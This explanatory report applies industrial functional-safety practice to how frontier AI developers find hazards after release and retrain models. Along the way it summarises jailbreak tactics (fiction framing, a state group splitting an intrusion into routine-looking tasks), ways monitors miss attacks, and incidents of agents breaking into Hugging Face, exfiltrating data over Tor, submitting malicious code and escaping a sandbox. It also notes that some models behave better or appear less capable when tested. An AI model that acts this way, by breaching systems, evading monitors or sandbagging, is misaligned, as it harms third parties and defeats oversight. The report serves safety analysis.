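# Hazards found after release and the retraining of frontier AI models

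## Why released models keep being changed

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability that any developer has reached, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers test these models before release, but some hazards are discovered only once a model is in use. A user may find a way round its refusals, a criminal may find a profitable application, or the model may take a harmful action that nobody asked for. The developer then adjusts the safeguards or retrains the model, and releases it again. Industrial engineers have long had procedures for a similar problem, when someone discovers that the control system of a running plant can fail dangerously. Their discipline, functional safety, provides a standard for judging what AI developers do.

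### From training run to product

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights in two stages. In the first, called pre-training, they run the model over billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but little consistency in how it responds to users.

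Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones, based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Each saved version of the weights is called a checkpoint. Developers also make most later repairs to the weights through post-training, because they can do so without repeating pre-training.

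Users never interact with a model's weights alone. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. In a typical commercial system, the developer places a system prompt before every conversation, with standing instructions on tone, tools and limits. Safeguard classifiers, which are separate, smaller models, check requests or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. Monitoring covers patterns over time, such as one account's requests over a month or a day of actions by an agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task largely by itself. Access rules determine who may use which capabilities.

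A developer can change each of these layers independently, but some changes are much more consequential than others. The developer can deploy a new system prompt or a stricter classifier threshold quickly, and withdraw it just as quickly. Retraining alters the weights, which every behaviour of the model depends on.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has all of these layers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers run the model with tools. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had at first reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a group of testers. The layers are separable, but a change in one can depend on another. For example, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more broadly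 when the company has flagged the user as potentially high risk, so a decision about an account triggers a behaviour trained into the weights.

Developers call the stacking of safeguards "defence in depth", and the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists it as the strategy they are adopting. The idea is that harm occurs only if every layer fails. The protection is strong if the layers fail for different reasons, but much weaker if a single trick, such as disguising a request as fiction, gets past both the classifier and the model's own training.

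### Four terms from functional safety

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that makes control systems perform their safety functions reliably enough. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The IEC's introduction to the standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. For example, a sensor that cuts the power to a motor before it overheats counts as functional safety, but heat-resistant insulation on the motor does not, although it protects against the same hazard. "Safety" here means freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or damage to health. AI developers also worry about harms such as fraud and computer intrusion, so the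 discipline's procedures carry over to AI better than its definition of harm does.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. IEC's standard example is a rotating blade under a hinged cover that an operator lifts to clean the machine. For a frontier model, a hazard is a behaviour or a way of using the model that can lead to harm, such as giving usable instructions for a poison or deleting files without permission. A hazard exists before anyone gets hurt, and engineers look for it by hazard analysis, ideally before the machine is built. IEC says engineers must consider the whole system and its environment. For example, the same model can be harmless in a chat window but hazardous when it has access to a company's servers.

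A safety requirement is a stated property that the system must have so that a hazard is adequately controlled. For the blade, the requirements might be that nobody can lift the cover more than 5 mm without the brake engaging, and that the blade stops within one second. A safety integrity requirement sets how likely the function must be to work when needed, and it becomes stricter with the severity of the injury and the frequency of exposure. A safeguard classifier resembles the interlock on the cover because it is a separate device with one protective job. Trained refusals resemble a machine whose ordinary controller also provides the protection, which IEC also allows. The comparison is weaker where a requirement is hard to express as a number. A developer can require that a classifier block 99% of a fixed set of jailbreaks, but no measurement like 5 mm defines "useful to a chemistry student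 and useless to a poisoner", so somebody has to judge each case.

The safety lifecycle is the sequence of phases that a functional safety standard prescribes, from concept and hazard analysis through specification, design, installation and validation to operation, modification and decommissioning. IEC (2022) illustrates the need for it with a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was specification in 44% of the incidents, design and implementation in 15%, installation and commissioning in 6%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and changes after commissioning in 20%. The last figure represents about seven incidents, so the percentages are rough. Still, most of the faults were already present when the systems entered service, and later changes, presumably including some meant as improvements, introduced a fair number.

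### Why hazards are left to find

The IEC considers it impossible in practice to determine every failure mode or test all possible behaviour, even for conventional programmable electronics. The range of possible inputs makes this harder for frontier models. The interlock on the blade responds to the position of a cover, whereas a language model accepts anything a person can write, in any order, over a conversation of any length. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a frontier model's capabilities also depend on context, prompting, connected tools and the systems that other companies build on it, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. They also find that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios, so some of the hazards that surface after release were foreseeable but had not been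 looked for.

Unlike metal fatigue, attackers adapt. When a model refuses a request, they reword it, and if they succeed, they may publish the method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, warns that developers are distributing biological and chemical capabilities with safeguards that people can consistently circumvent. A test built from last year's jailbreaks only shows resistance to last year's attacks. For Astra, OpenAI ran such tests to catch old weaknesses that had returned, and also ran new rounds of automated attacks. Developers clearly need both kinds of testing. The Singapore document adds that some models can tell when they are being tested, and may then behave better or appear less capable than they are.

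The ways people use a model also change after its release. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* draws on a 0.1% sample of users who opened accounts between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, these users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. Developers add new uses too. On September 29, 2026, 26 days after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) amended the model's system card, the document that sets out its safety testing, to cover "dots", a new line of always-on agents that run on Astra. A hazard analysis for a chatbot may not hold for an always-on agent.

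The last reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose that a harmful behaviour occurs on average once in 10 million conversations, and that the developer examines 1 million conversations before release. Each conversation is free of the behaviour with probability 1 − 10⁻⁷. If the conversations are independent, the probability that the whole test is free of it is

(1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ e^−0.1 ≈ 0.905.

The test therefore misses the behaviour about 90% of the time. At 1 billion conversations a day, it appears about 100 times a day. The developer would have to examine about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and users would have that many in the first 43 minutes.

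A billion conversations a day is a rough figure, and somewhat high for ChatGPT in mid-2025. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, from the United Nations University, reports that people were sending it more than 2.5 billion messages a day by then, and a conversation usually contains several messages. At a tenth of the traffic, the behaviour would still appear ten times a day. The calculation also assumes that test conversations resemble real ones. Testers are more likely to find the behaviour than it suggests if they concentrate on dangerous subjects, and less likely if they have never thought of the relevant subject.

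Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to close part of this gap by extrapolation. They estimated each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Many queries that a model nearly always refuses still have a small, nonzero probability. If the queries in actual use have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and the few queries with the highest probabilities often account for much of it. The researchers converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and found that the top scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse came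 within a factor of ten of the true value.

Such a forecast is useful because a developer can act on it before anybody is harmed. But the evaluators must already know which behaviour they are looking for, and the test queries must come from the same population as the real ones. The simulated attackers in the misuse experiments also did not adapt to refusals. The method therefore addresses rarity but not the other three reasons.

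### Learning from release, and who pays for it

If tests cannot find every hazard, developers can use release to find more. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. The developer releases a system, learns from how people use it, refines the safeguards, and applies the lessons to the next system. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this approach on the view that AI develops as a series of gradually stronger systems, so developers can learn from each one about the next. If powerful AI instead came in a single jump, they could only rehearse for it and treat weak systems with outsized caution. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* adds that people need time to adjust to more capable AI and should have a say in it. The company repeated its case for iterative deployment in July 2026, after unexpected behaviour had led it to pause internal access to a long-running model. "No fixed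 evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", it wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

The main objection to finding hazards after release is that users and bystanders bear the risk. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quoted Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. Chaudhry called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and argued that gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully mitigated them. Clinical trials also discover harms by exposing people to them, but trials have rules for stopping and their participants have consented, unlike someone whose server an AI agent attacks.

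Releasing in stages partly solves this problem. In the example above, a developer that opens the model to 1% of the traffic should expect one occurrence a day instead of 100. If someone notices the first few and the fix works, most users never encounter the fault. Some still will, and whether that is tolerable depends on how bad one occurrence is and whether anyone can undo it. An offensive answer is acceptable for the sake of learning, but usable help with a pathogen is not, and the doctrine is no reason to relax testing before release for harms that severe.

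Some of the criticism comes from people who accept gradual release. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, wrote on X that the company's 2019 release of GPT-2, in increments and with lessons shared at each step, was already iterative deployment. He objected that OpenAI now described that caution as a mistake, and so seemed to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would hold anything back. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the approach works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and doubted that OpenAI's systems would differ so little. OpenAI concedes some of this, describing insights from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. Use does reveal problems that tests miss, but it is harder to know how much of what it reveals still applies after the next change.

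Exposure to a frontier model's hazards begins before public release, because the operation phase, when a system is in real use, includes use inside the developer's own company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it believed its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. For Astra, the company also put controls on internal use, including stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment evaluation that the model must pass before staff may use it.

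From that first internal use onward, developers of frontier models repeatedly find hazards, change the model and put it back to work, and it is unclear whether they are maintaining one design or continuously producing new ones. Maintenance keeps an item in the condition its designers specified. When a technician replaces the worn brake on the blade with an identical one, the old test results still apply. A redesign produces a different item, which needs its own evidence. Adjusting a classifier threshold looks closer to maintenance because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, but retraining to remove one jailbreak may change answers on subjects the developer didn't mean to affect. In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) considered the much simpler case of an AI component inside an industrial safety system. They had to add lifecycle phases for monitoring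 the component and deciding when to retrain it, and they noted that existing functional safety standards do not cover those phases.

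## What functional safety requires when the field reveals a hazard

Until the 1980s, engineers built the logic of industrial safety systems from electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that software belonged in such systems. In *Functional safety*, Lundteigen (2026) describes their objections: software was harder to verify than wiring, its faults could stay hidden until rare operating conditions triggered them, and because it was so easy to change, an update might introduce new faults. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, gave the industry a way to use software despite these concerns. Under the standard, engineers may change the software of a safety system in service, but every change must follow a set procedure.

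Most of the requirements are in three clauses of IEC 61508. In Part 1, which covers the whole system, clause 7.15 deals with operation, maintenance and repair, and clause 7.16 with modification. The third is clause 7.8 of Part 3, on software. The Part 1 clause numbers date from the 1998 edition and are unchanged in IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition. The 2010 edition is still the latest published. IEC's final vote on the new Part 1 is due to close on November 13, 2026. The third edition should appear in early 2027, according to *Standards Development*, a page by The 61508 Association, an industry group that takes part in revising the standard.

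### Records from the field

Clause 7.15 requires the people who run a safety system to keep a chronological record. In IEC (1997), a late draft of the first edition, this record includes the results of audits and tests, faults found in routine maintenance, every modification, and, for each demand on the system, its time, its cause and how the system performed. A demand occurs when the safety function has to act. For the rotating blade under its hinged cover, this happens whenever somebody lifts the cover while the blade is turning.

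Recording demands as well as failures has a practical purpose. When designers decide how reliable the interlock must be, they have to assume how often people will need it. Suppose they expect one demand every ten years, and the interlock fails on 1 demand in 100. The expected frequency of an exposed, moving blade is then

0.1 per year × 0.01 = 0.001 per year,

or once in 1,000 years. If the record shows that impatient operators actually lift the cover once a year, the frequency is 0.01 per year, or once in a century, although the interlock is exactly as reliable as its designers promised. A log of failures alone would probably show nothing wrong for decades. IEC's example of a maintenance model therefore has engineers compare the recorded rates of demand and failure with those in the original risk analysis. If either rate is higher than predicted, they revise the analysis, and if the system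 no longer reduces the risk enough, they request a modification.

The same arithmetic applies to a safeguard classifier. If it misses 1% of harmful requests and the number of such requests grows tenfold, ten times as many get through, even though the classifier's measured performance has not changed.

IEC distinguishes systematic failures from random ones, such as a brake pad wearing out at a time nobody can predict exactly. Replacing the pad is maintenance. A systematic failure follows from a definite cause. By the IEC 61508 definition, which ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) repeats, only a modification of the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar can eliminate it. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic. A language model's failures are too, even though its answers vary from one attempt to the next, because the tendency to give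 a bad answer is in the weights and every fresh copy has it. A developer can restart a crashed server as maintenance, but any lasting repair of a jailbreak is a modification.

### From request to log

In a hypothetical case, a routine test of the blade's interlock shows that the blade takes 1.4 seconds to stop, when the requirement allows one second. Technicians trace the delay to a software filter, which holds back the signal for 0.4 seconds so that vibration of the cover doesn't trigger the brake.

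Under clause 7.16, they need an authorised request before they can modify the system by shortening the filter. The request must state the hazards that the change may affect, the proposed change and the reasons for it. IEC accepts reasons such as accidents, systematic faults, new legislation, disappointing audit results, and a change in the equipment or the way people use it. OpenAI's addition of always-on agents to Astra would count as a change of use, even if nobody had seen the agents misbehave.

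The next step is an impact analysis, which identifies the functions and hazards the change can affect. It must include enough hazard and risk analysis to determine how far back in the safety lifecycle the engineers must go and how thoroughly they must repeat the later phases. Shortening the filter should restore the one-second stop, but it might also let vibration trip the brake several times a shift. Operators who keep losing production may then tape down the sensor, which would leave the machine more dangerous than it was before the change. The analysts must also consider other changes under way, such as a heavier blade that another team may be about to fit.

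IEC requires the analysts to consider safety during the work as well as after it. Lundteigen explains that a plant must compensate for a safety function that is temporarily out of service and monitor the substitute measures. In this case the simplest substitute is to leave the machine switched off. An AI developer that discovers a hole in a classifier has a similar choice. It can restrict the affected capability until the new classifier is ready, or keep it available and accept the exposure in the meantime.

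Engineers document the analysis, and permission to make the change depends on its results, so the decision to consider a change is separate from the decision to make it. ABB, a maker of industrial control systems, advises in *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* that competent people who did not write the assessment should review and approve it.

If the change affects functional safety, the engineers return to "an appropriate phase" of the lifecycle and repeat all the later phases. IEC leaves the choice of phase to the impact analysis, while ABB specifies the first phase that the modification affects. In the example, the one-second requirement is sound but the software fails to meet it, so the engineers go back to software design, then repeat coding, testing, integration and validation. If the requirement itself were wrong, perhaps because an operator's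 hand can reach the blade in 0.7 seconds, they would have to go back to the safety requirements, and possibly to the hazard analysis. IEC notes that a new hazard analysis may lead to a different safety integrity level, the standard's grade for how reliable a safety function must be.

This choice of phase applies well to AI. When a model gives harmful advice, either it failed to follow the developer's policy or the policy allowed the advice. If the policy allowed it, training the model to follow the policy more faithfully will make things worse.

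When engineers repeat validation, the check that the finished system meets its safety requirements, IEC warns them not to assume that test procedures from the original installation will work on equipment already in operation. They first have to check that those procedures are still valid and practicable. Finally, they log the modification, with references to the request, the impact analysis, the re-verification and revalidation results, and every document affected. Whoever investigates the next fault can then find out why the filter has its present length.

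The draft also specifies who should judge the result. The more harm a failure could cause, the more independent the assessors must be from the developers, for modifications as well as original designs. One independent person is enough if the worst outcome is a minor injury. If several people could die, IEC highly recommends at least an independent department, and favours an independent organisation if the design is complex or the technology new. If very many people could die, it recommends an independent organisation in every case. A change to a model's safeguards against helping with pathogens would belong in this last category. A company's own assessors may qualify as an independent organisation, but only if their management and resources are separate from those of the main developers.

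### Additional rules for software

The 61508 Association (2023) has turned the software part of the standard into a checklist for assessors. Under clause 7.8, assessors look for an impact analysis that is traceable to a particular bug report or change request and identifies the area of the software to be changed. They also expect the plan to name the people who will make, approve and validate the change, and state their competence. After the change, engineers reverify the modified modules and any others the change affects. They run regression tests to find behaviour that was acceptable in the old version and is worse in the new one, and they revalidate the complete system. IEC has added requirements on regression testing to the third edition.

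Much of the checklist concerns configuration management, which means tracking exactly which version of everything is in use. Assessors expect it to cover the source code, safety requirements, test plans, test results, and all the tools used to create or test the software. The developer must be able to rebuild earlier versions and must keep master copies for as long as a release remains in operation. For a frontier model, the equivalent list would include the training data, the training code, the graders that assigned rewards, and the checkpoints. A saved checkpoint is enough to roll back to an earlier version, but not to reconstruct how the model came to behave as it does, which an investigator would want to know.

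The checklist also includes assurance that new software replaces earlier versions "completely and correctly". This is harder when a developer offers a model through several channels, because repairing the version in the developer's own application does not repair the old version that customers reach through a cloud provider.

### Later standards, and hazards without faults

IEC 61508 mainly addresses failures, in which equipment does something its designers did not intend. Its procedures for learning from use also assume a plant whose operator keeps records. Road vehicles fit neither assumption very well, and the standards for them go further.

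ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in the field for potential safety problems, and to handle changes through a request, an impact analysis, a documented decision and a record of the work. The steps resemble those of clause 7.16, but the information is harder to get because a car maker, unlike a factory that logs its own machines, has to combine warranty claims, workshop reports and complaints from many owners.

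ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without any fault. A camera and its software may work as designed and still mistake a white lorry for bright sky. The cause may be an incomplete specification or the limits of what the system can perceive, and the standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. Engineers who apply it classify scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. Before release, they try to discover as many of the unknown hazardous scenarios as they can. Since they will never discover all of them, the standard also includes watching for new hazards during operation, assessing the risk, and acting on it.

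This description fits frontier models much better than the idea of a fault does. When a model answers a jailbreak, it performs the same calculation as always with nothing inside it broken, but its training did not prepare it for that input.

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, connects monitoring to a safety case through safety performance indicators. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in that argument. If the claim is that a driverless car stops for school buses, the indicator might be the number of illegal passes per 10,000 encounters with stopped buses. If the number exceeds the threshold, the claim is no longer supported, and the developer has to correct the vehicle or the argument even if nobody has been hurt. An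 AI developer could attach similar indicators to claims about its classifiers. They would give earlier warning than a count of accidents, but they would cover only the claims that somebody had thought to make.

Machine learning adds the problem of retraining. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the vehicle standards to machine-learned components, including their data, training and monitoring in use. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives non-binding guidance on AI in functional safety generally. According to the report, the central difficulty is that as people keep improving a model, its behaviour moves away from the behaviour they rigorously tested, which undermines the evidence for its safety. Retraining on field data can also make a model worse at rare situations that may be critical to safety, because most new observations are of common situations and give those more weight.

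Myklebust and colleagues have proposed an architecture for controlling such changes. One component monitors the AI's inputs and outputs for drift, meaning a gradual departure from the conditions of its training. A human supervisor receives the findings and decides what to do. A separate component then retrains the AI offline, so that engineers can verify the new version before it replaces the old one. A simple backup system can take over in the meantime. In a chemical plant, the backup might close a valve. For a general-purpose model, it could only be a refusal or a switch to an older model, and some users would be relying on the newer one.

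In the same presentation, they described TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469, as the document that would turn guidance into requirements. IEC 61508 will not provide a full set of these requirements. IEC's draft of the new Part 1 clarifies how AI relates to the standard's scope, but limits the related requirements to hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers readers to outside guidance.

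### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, went through the sequence from detection to re-release in late 2025, and much of the public evidence of the hazard came from outside the company. In September, a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off, with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, were recording similar incidents, and by late November the school district had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year.

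Waymo responded by changing the driving software, and no car had to visit a workshop. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which, by its account, had already received the corrected version by November 17.

The violations continued. The Austin district reported five in November, after Waymo had told it about software updates, and asked the company to stop operating around schools during pickup and drop-off. The district recorded more after the recall, some in January 2026. That month the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened its own investigation.

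Waymo had installed its modification in every car, but the operating record from Austin showed further violations after the update, so the modification had not removed the hazard. A completion rate of 100% establishes only which software the cars are running. Under the IEC procedure in clause 7.16, the new violations would justify another modification request and another impact analysis. The district's proposal to keep the cars away from schools was a compensating measure of the kind that plants use while a safety function is unreliable.

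It is harder to tell whether the update helped, because the district's figures count illegal passes but not how often Waymo's cars encountered a stopped bus. If the cars had encountered twice as many stopped buses after the update and passed the same number illegally, the rate would have fallen by half. This is why IEC asks for a record of demands alongside the record of failures. Even a much lower rate would have been awkward to defend, though, since the law requires drivers to stop every time.

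### Four assumptions behind the procedure

The school-bus hazard was in some ways easy to deal with. Everybody agreed on what the car should have done, and the buses did not change their behaviour in response to the update. Functional safety engineers can usually count on these conditions and on some knowledge of how their system is built, but developers of frontier models often can't.

Functional safety requires a specified function, because engineers validate a modification against a specification. The 61508 Association tells assessors to check that a representative sample of the software safety requirements is precise, unambiguous and suitable for verification. Machine learning starts from data instead, and ISO/IEC lists the lack of a prior specification among the problems of verifying AI. A language model's written policy leaves much to judgement, so its developer may in practice turn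 a newly found hazard into examples and tests, which then serve as the specification. A retrained model can pass all the tests and still provide the same harmful help in a form that neither the examples nor the tests include.

Functional safety requires a traceable link from requirement to component. In the interlock, an engineer can trace the one-second requirement to the filter, and the filter to a few lines of code, so an impact analysis can identify the software to be changed. A trained refusal has no comparable location, because it results from weights that also contribute to chemistry lessons, translation and programming. ISO/IEC names the "non-separability of particular system behaviour" as another problem of verification. The layers around the model are easier to trace. A classifier for questions about chemical weapons has a single function, and its developer can record which version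 blocked which request. But the classifier is also a trained model, so the requirement cannot be traced to a particular part of it.

**Changes with bounded effects.** The checklist distinguishes modules that engineers changed from modules that the change affected, which is useful only if most of the software is in neither group. Assessors therefore look for designs made of distinct modules with few connections between them, and for evidence that safety functions and other functions do not interfere with each other. The effects of retraining are not bounded in this way. A developer can predict some side effects, such as over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), but has no diagram from which to derive a complete list.

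The impact analysis therefore has to rely partly on experiment. A developer can retrain a copy of the model, measure what changed and discard the copy if the results are bad. This reverses part of the IEC's order, because the developer learns most of what it knows about the impact after making the change. The process can still be safe if the decision that matters is whether to release the new version, and if somebody is prepared to say no. An interlock engineer would have better grounds for confidence, because she can explain why a change to the filter does not affect the motor's temperature sensor, whereas the model's developer can only report that its tests found no difference.

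**Hazards that do not adapt to the fix.** Operators do sometimes respond to a safety device, as the taped-down sensor illustrates, and an impact analysis ought to anticipate it. But they are trying to get their work done, and they rarely search for new ways to expose the blade. Attackers of AI models do search, and a fix that works gives them a reason to. Suppose that a repaired classifier lets through only 1% of attempts that use a known jailbreak. If one attacker in ten switches to a variant that works half the time, and the others carry on as before, the overall success rate is

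0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059,

or about 6%, nearly six times the rate in the test. The test result was correct for the attack it measured, but the release itself changed the mix of attacks. A fall in the number of known jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that misuse has fallen, unless the developer is also looking for attacks that it doesn't yet recognise.

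## Finding and reporting hazards in a released model

Attacks that nobody yet recognises are hard to find partly because of the volume of conversations. At a billion a day, staff can read only a tiny fraction. Developers therefore investigate accounts, use software to pick out suspicious traffic, pay outsiders to attack the model, and follow reports from users, researchers and journalists. Each of these methods misses some hazards, and a finding may never reach the people who could act on it.

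### Inside the developer's own traffic

Take again the behaviour that occurs once in 10 million conversations, or 100 times a day. Suppose that a safeguard classifier flags 90% of these cases and also, by mistake, 0.1% of harmless conversations. Its daily flags would then include

100 × 0.9 = 90 real cases, and 1,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000,000 false alarms,

so only about one flag in 11,000 is genuine. A slower and more capable model can recheck the flagged conversations. If it dismisses 99.9% of the false alarms and keeps most of the real cases, about 1,000 false alarms remain, which a team of people can read. This assumes that the two models make different mistakes. A strange phrasing that confuses one may well confuse the other.

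Classifiers also need a category to look for. Anthropic built Clio to find patterns nobody had listed in advance. As Tamkin and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024), a language model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Analysts look at the groups instead of the conversations, and the system discards any group with too few distinct users. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the known topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic also used it to find networks of accounts producing search-engine spam, although each conversation looked harmless by itself.

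Clio's minimum group size protects privacy, but it also hides any method that only one or two people use. Clio is therefore much better at detecting a new scam that hundreds of people are trying than one skilled person planning a poisoning. In 2025 Anthropic adapted the approach to agents that operate a computer. A model summarises each session and then summarises the summaries, which can reveal a click farm even when each click is harmless on its own.

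Investigators can detect more misuse by following an account over weeks. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an intrusion campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and divided the intrusion into small tasks that looked routine. They targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. The campaign was recognisable from the account histories but not from any single request. This kind of investigation fails if attackers spread the tasks over several companies' models, because each company sees only its own share.

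Companies publish some of these cases in threat reports. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. The count includes only networks OpenAI caught and chose to describe, so a rise could mean more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

### When the developer cannot look

Some business customers have agreements under which the developer does not store their prompts or the model's answers. A classifier can still block a request while the model is answering it, but the developer cannot search the exchanges later. When a researcher reports a new jailbreak, a developer with 30 days of logs can look for earlier uses of it, find the accounts responsible and estimate how common the attack is. Without logs, it can only detect uses that occur after the report. Anthropic also excludes customers with these agreements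 from Clio's analysis, so a pattern of misuse confined to them would not appear there.

The developer loses much more when it publishes a model's weights, because anybody with enough hardware can then run a private copy. The developer receives no logs from that copy, has no account to suspend and cannot install a new classifier. The user can also retrain the copy to remove its refusals. The developer can learn about hazards only from outside sources, such as research papers, police investigations and public statements. In functional safety terms, it has lost both the record of demands and the ability to modify the installed system.

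Use inside an organisation that controls the machines is at the other extreme. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes an incident in its own testing on July 28, 2026. Its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. They stopped all related evaluations.

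This quick work depended on a complete record of the agent's actions. But the agent's use of Tor set off the alarm, and staff found the malicious code change only when they examined the run. An agent that submitted the same change over an ordinary connection might not have set off that alarm. To detect harmful actions by its own agents, a developer therefore has to analyse the actions as well as the network traffic.

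### Users, databases and paid attackers

Users are good at noticing failures that affect them, such as a deleted file or an insulting answer, but they are a poor source of information on misuse, because someone who has just obtained instructions for a weapon has no reason to report it. Reporting forms can also leave no room for useful details. For *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, tested Google's reporting tools. They could mark a single answer as unsafe but could not describe a method that produces such answers. They received no acknowledgement and could not track the report.

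Incident databases collect cases from many developers. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's incident monitor, records that a model reached the internet through a configuration flaw during a security test. The entry includes an AI-generated summary and explains why the monitor classes the event as an incident or a hazard. Another laboratory could use the entry to help check its own test environments, but its engineers would need the configuration and logs to reproduce the failure. Databases that depend on public accounts also miss unpublicized cases and contain more cases from companies that attract journalists.

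Bug bounties, in which a developer pays for reports of flaws, produce much more detailed findings. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration model protected by new classifiers. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them got past all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests. These figures give a rough measure of the effort an attack took at the time. But participants worked on questions Anthropic had set, so the exercise could not reveal a category of harm that Anthropic had left out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that many bounties run for only one or two months and cover very specific methods or products, while attackers work all year.

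Independent researchers choose their own targets, so they are more likely to find something the developer didn't think of. One study found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining public techniques. A developer could have run the same search, but it evidently had not found or fixed these jailbreaks, so it needed someone else to report them.

### Why reports go unanswered

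Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers often have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak. As of August 2026, they could find concrete reporting routes at only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both offer bounties for findings on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a researcher must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Under Anthropic's NDA, participants may not disclose even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. A researcher who probes a model without an invitation may also violate its terms of use, and legal protections written for ordinary security research may not apply.

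xAI's bounty page directs people with model problems to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received an automated reply and nothing further.

The two authors suspect that fear of liability contributes to such silences, because a company that acknowledges a report creates a record that plaintiffs could later use to establish negligence. They cite legal scholars' warnings about this incentive and OpenAI's support, since withdrawn, for a bill limiting liability for mass harm. This evidence makes the motive plausible but doesn't show that it explains any particular unanswered message, since an understaffed inbox would produce the same result. Whatever the reason, a researcher with a serious finding and no reply is in the same position. The authors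 draw heavily on their own dealings with developers. Gleave's organisation tests models for several of them, which gives him unusual knowledge and a stake in how such testing is organised.

Google argues instead that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given a few examples. Each side may be right about some attacks. But even if every repair took a year, that would not justify turning reports away, because a developer could meanwhile restrict the affected capability or search its logs for people already using the method.

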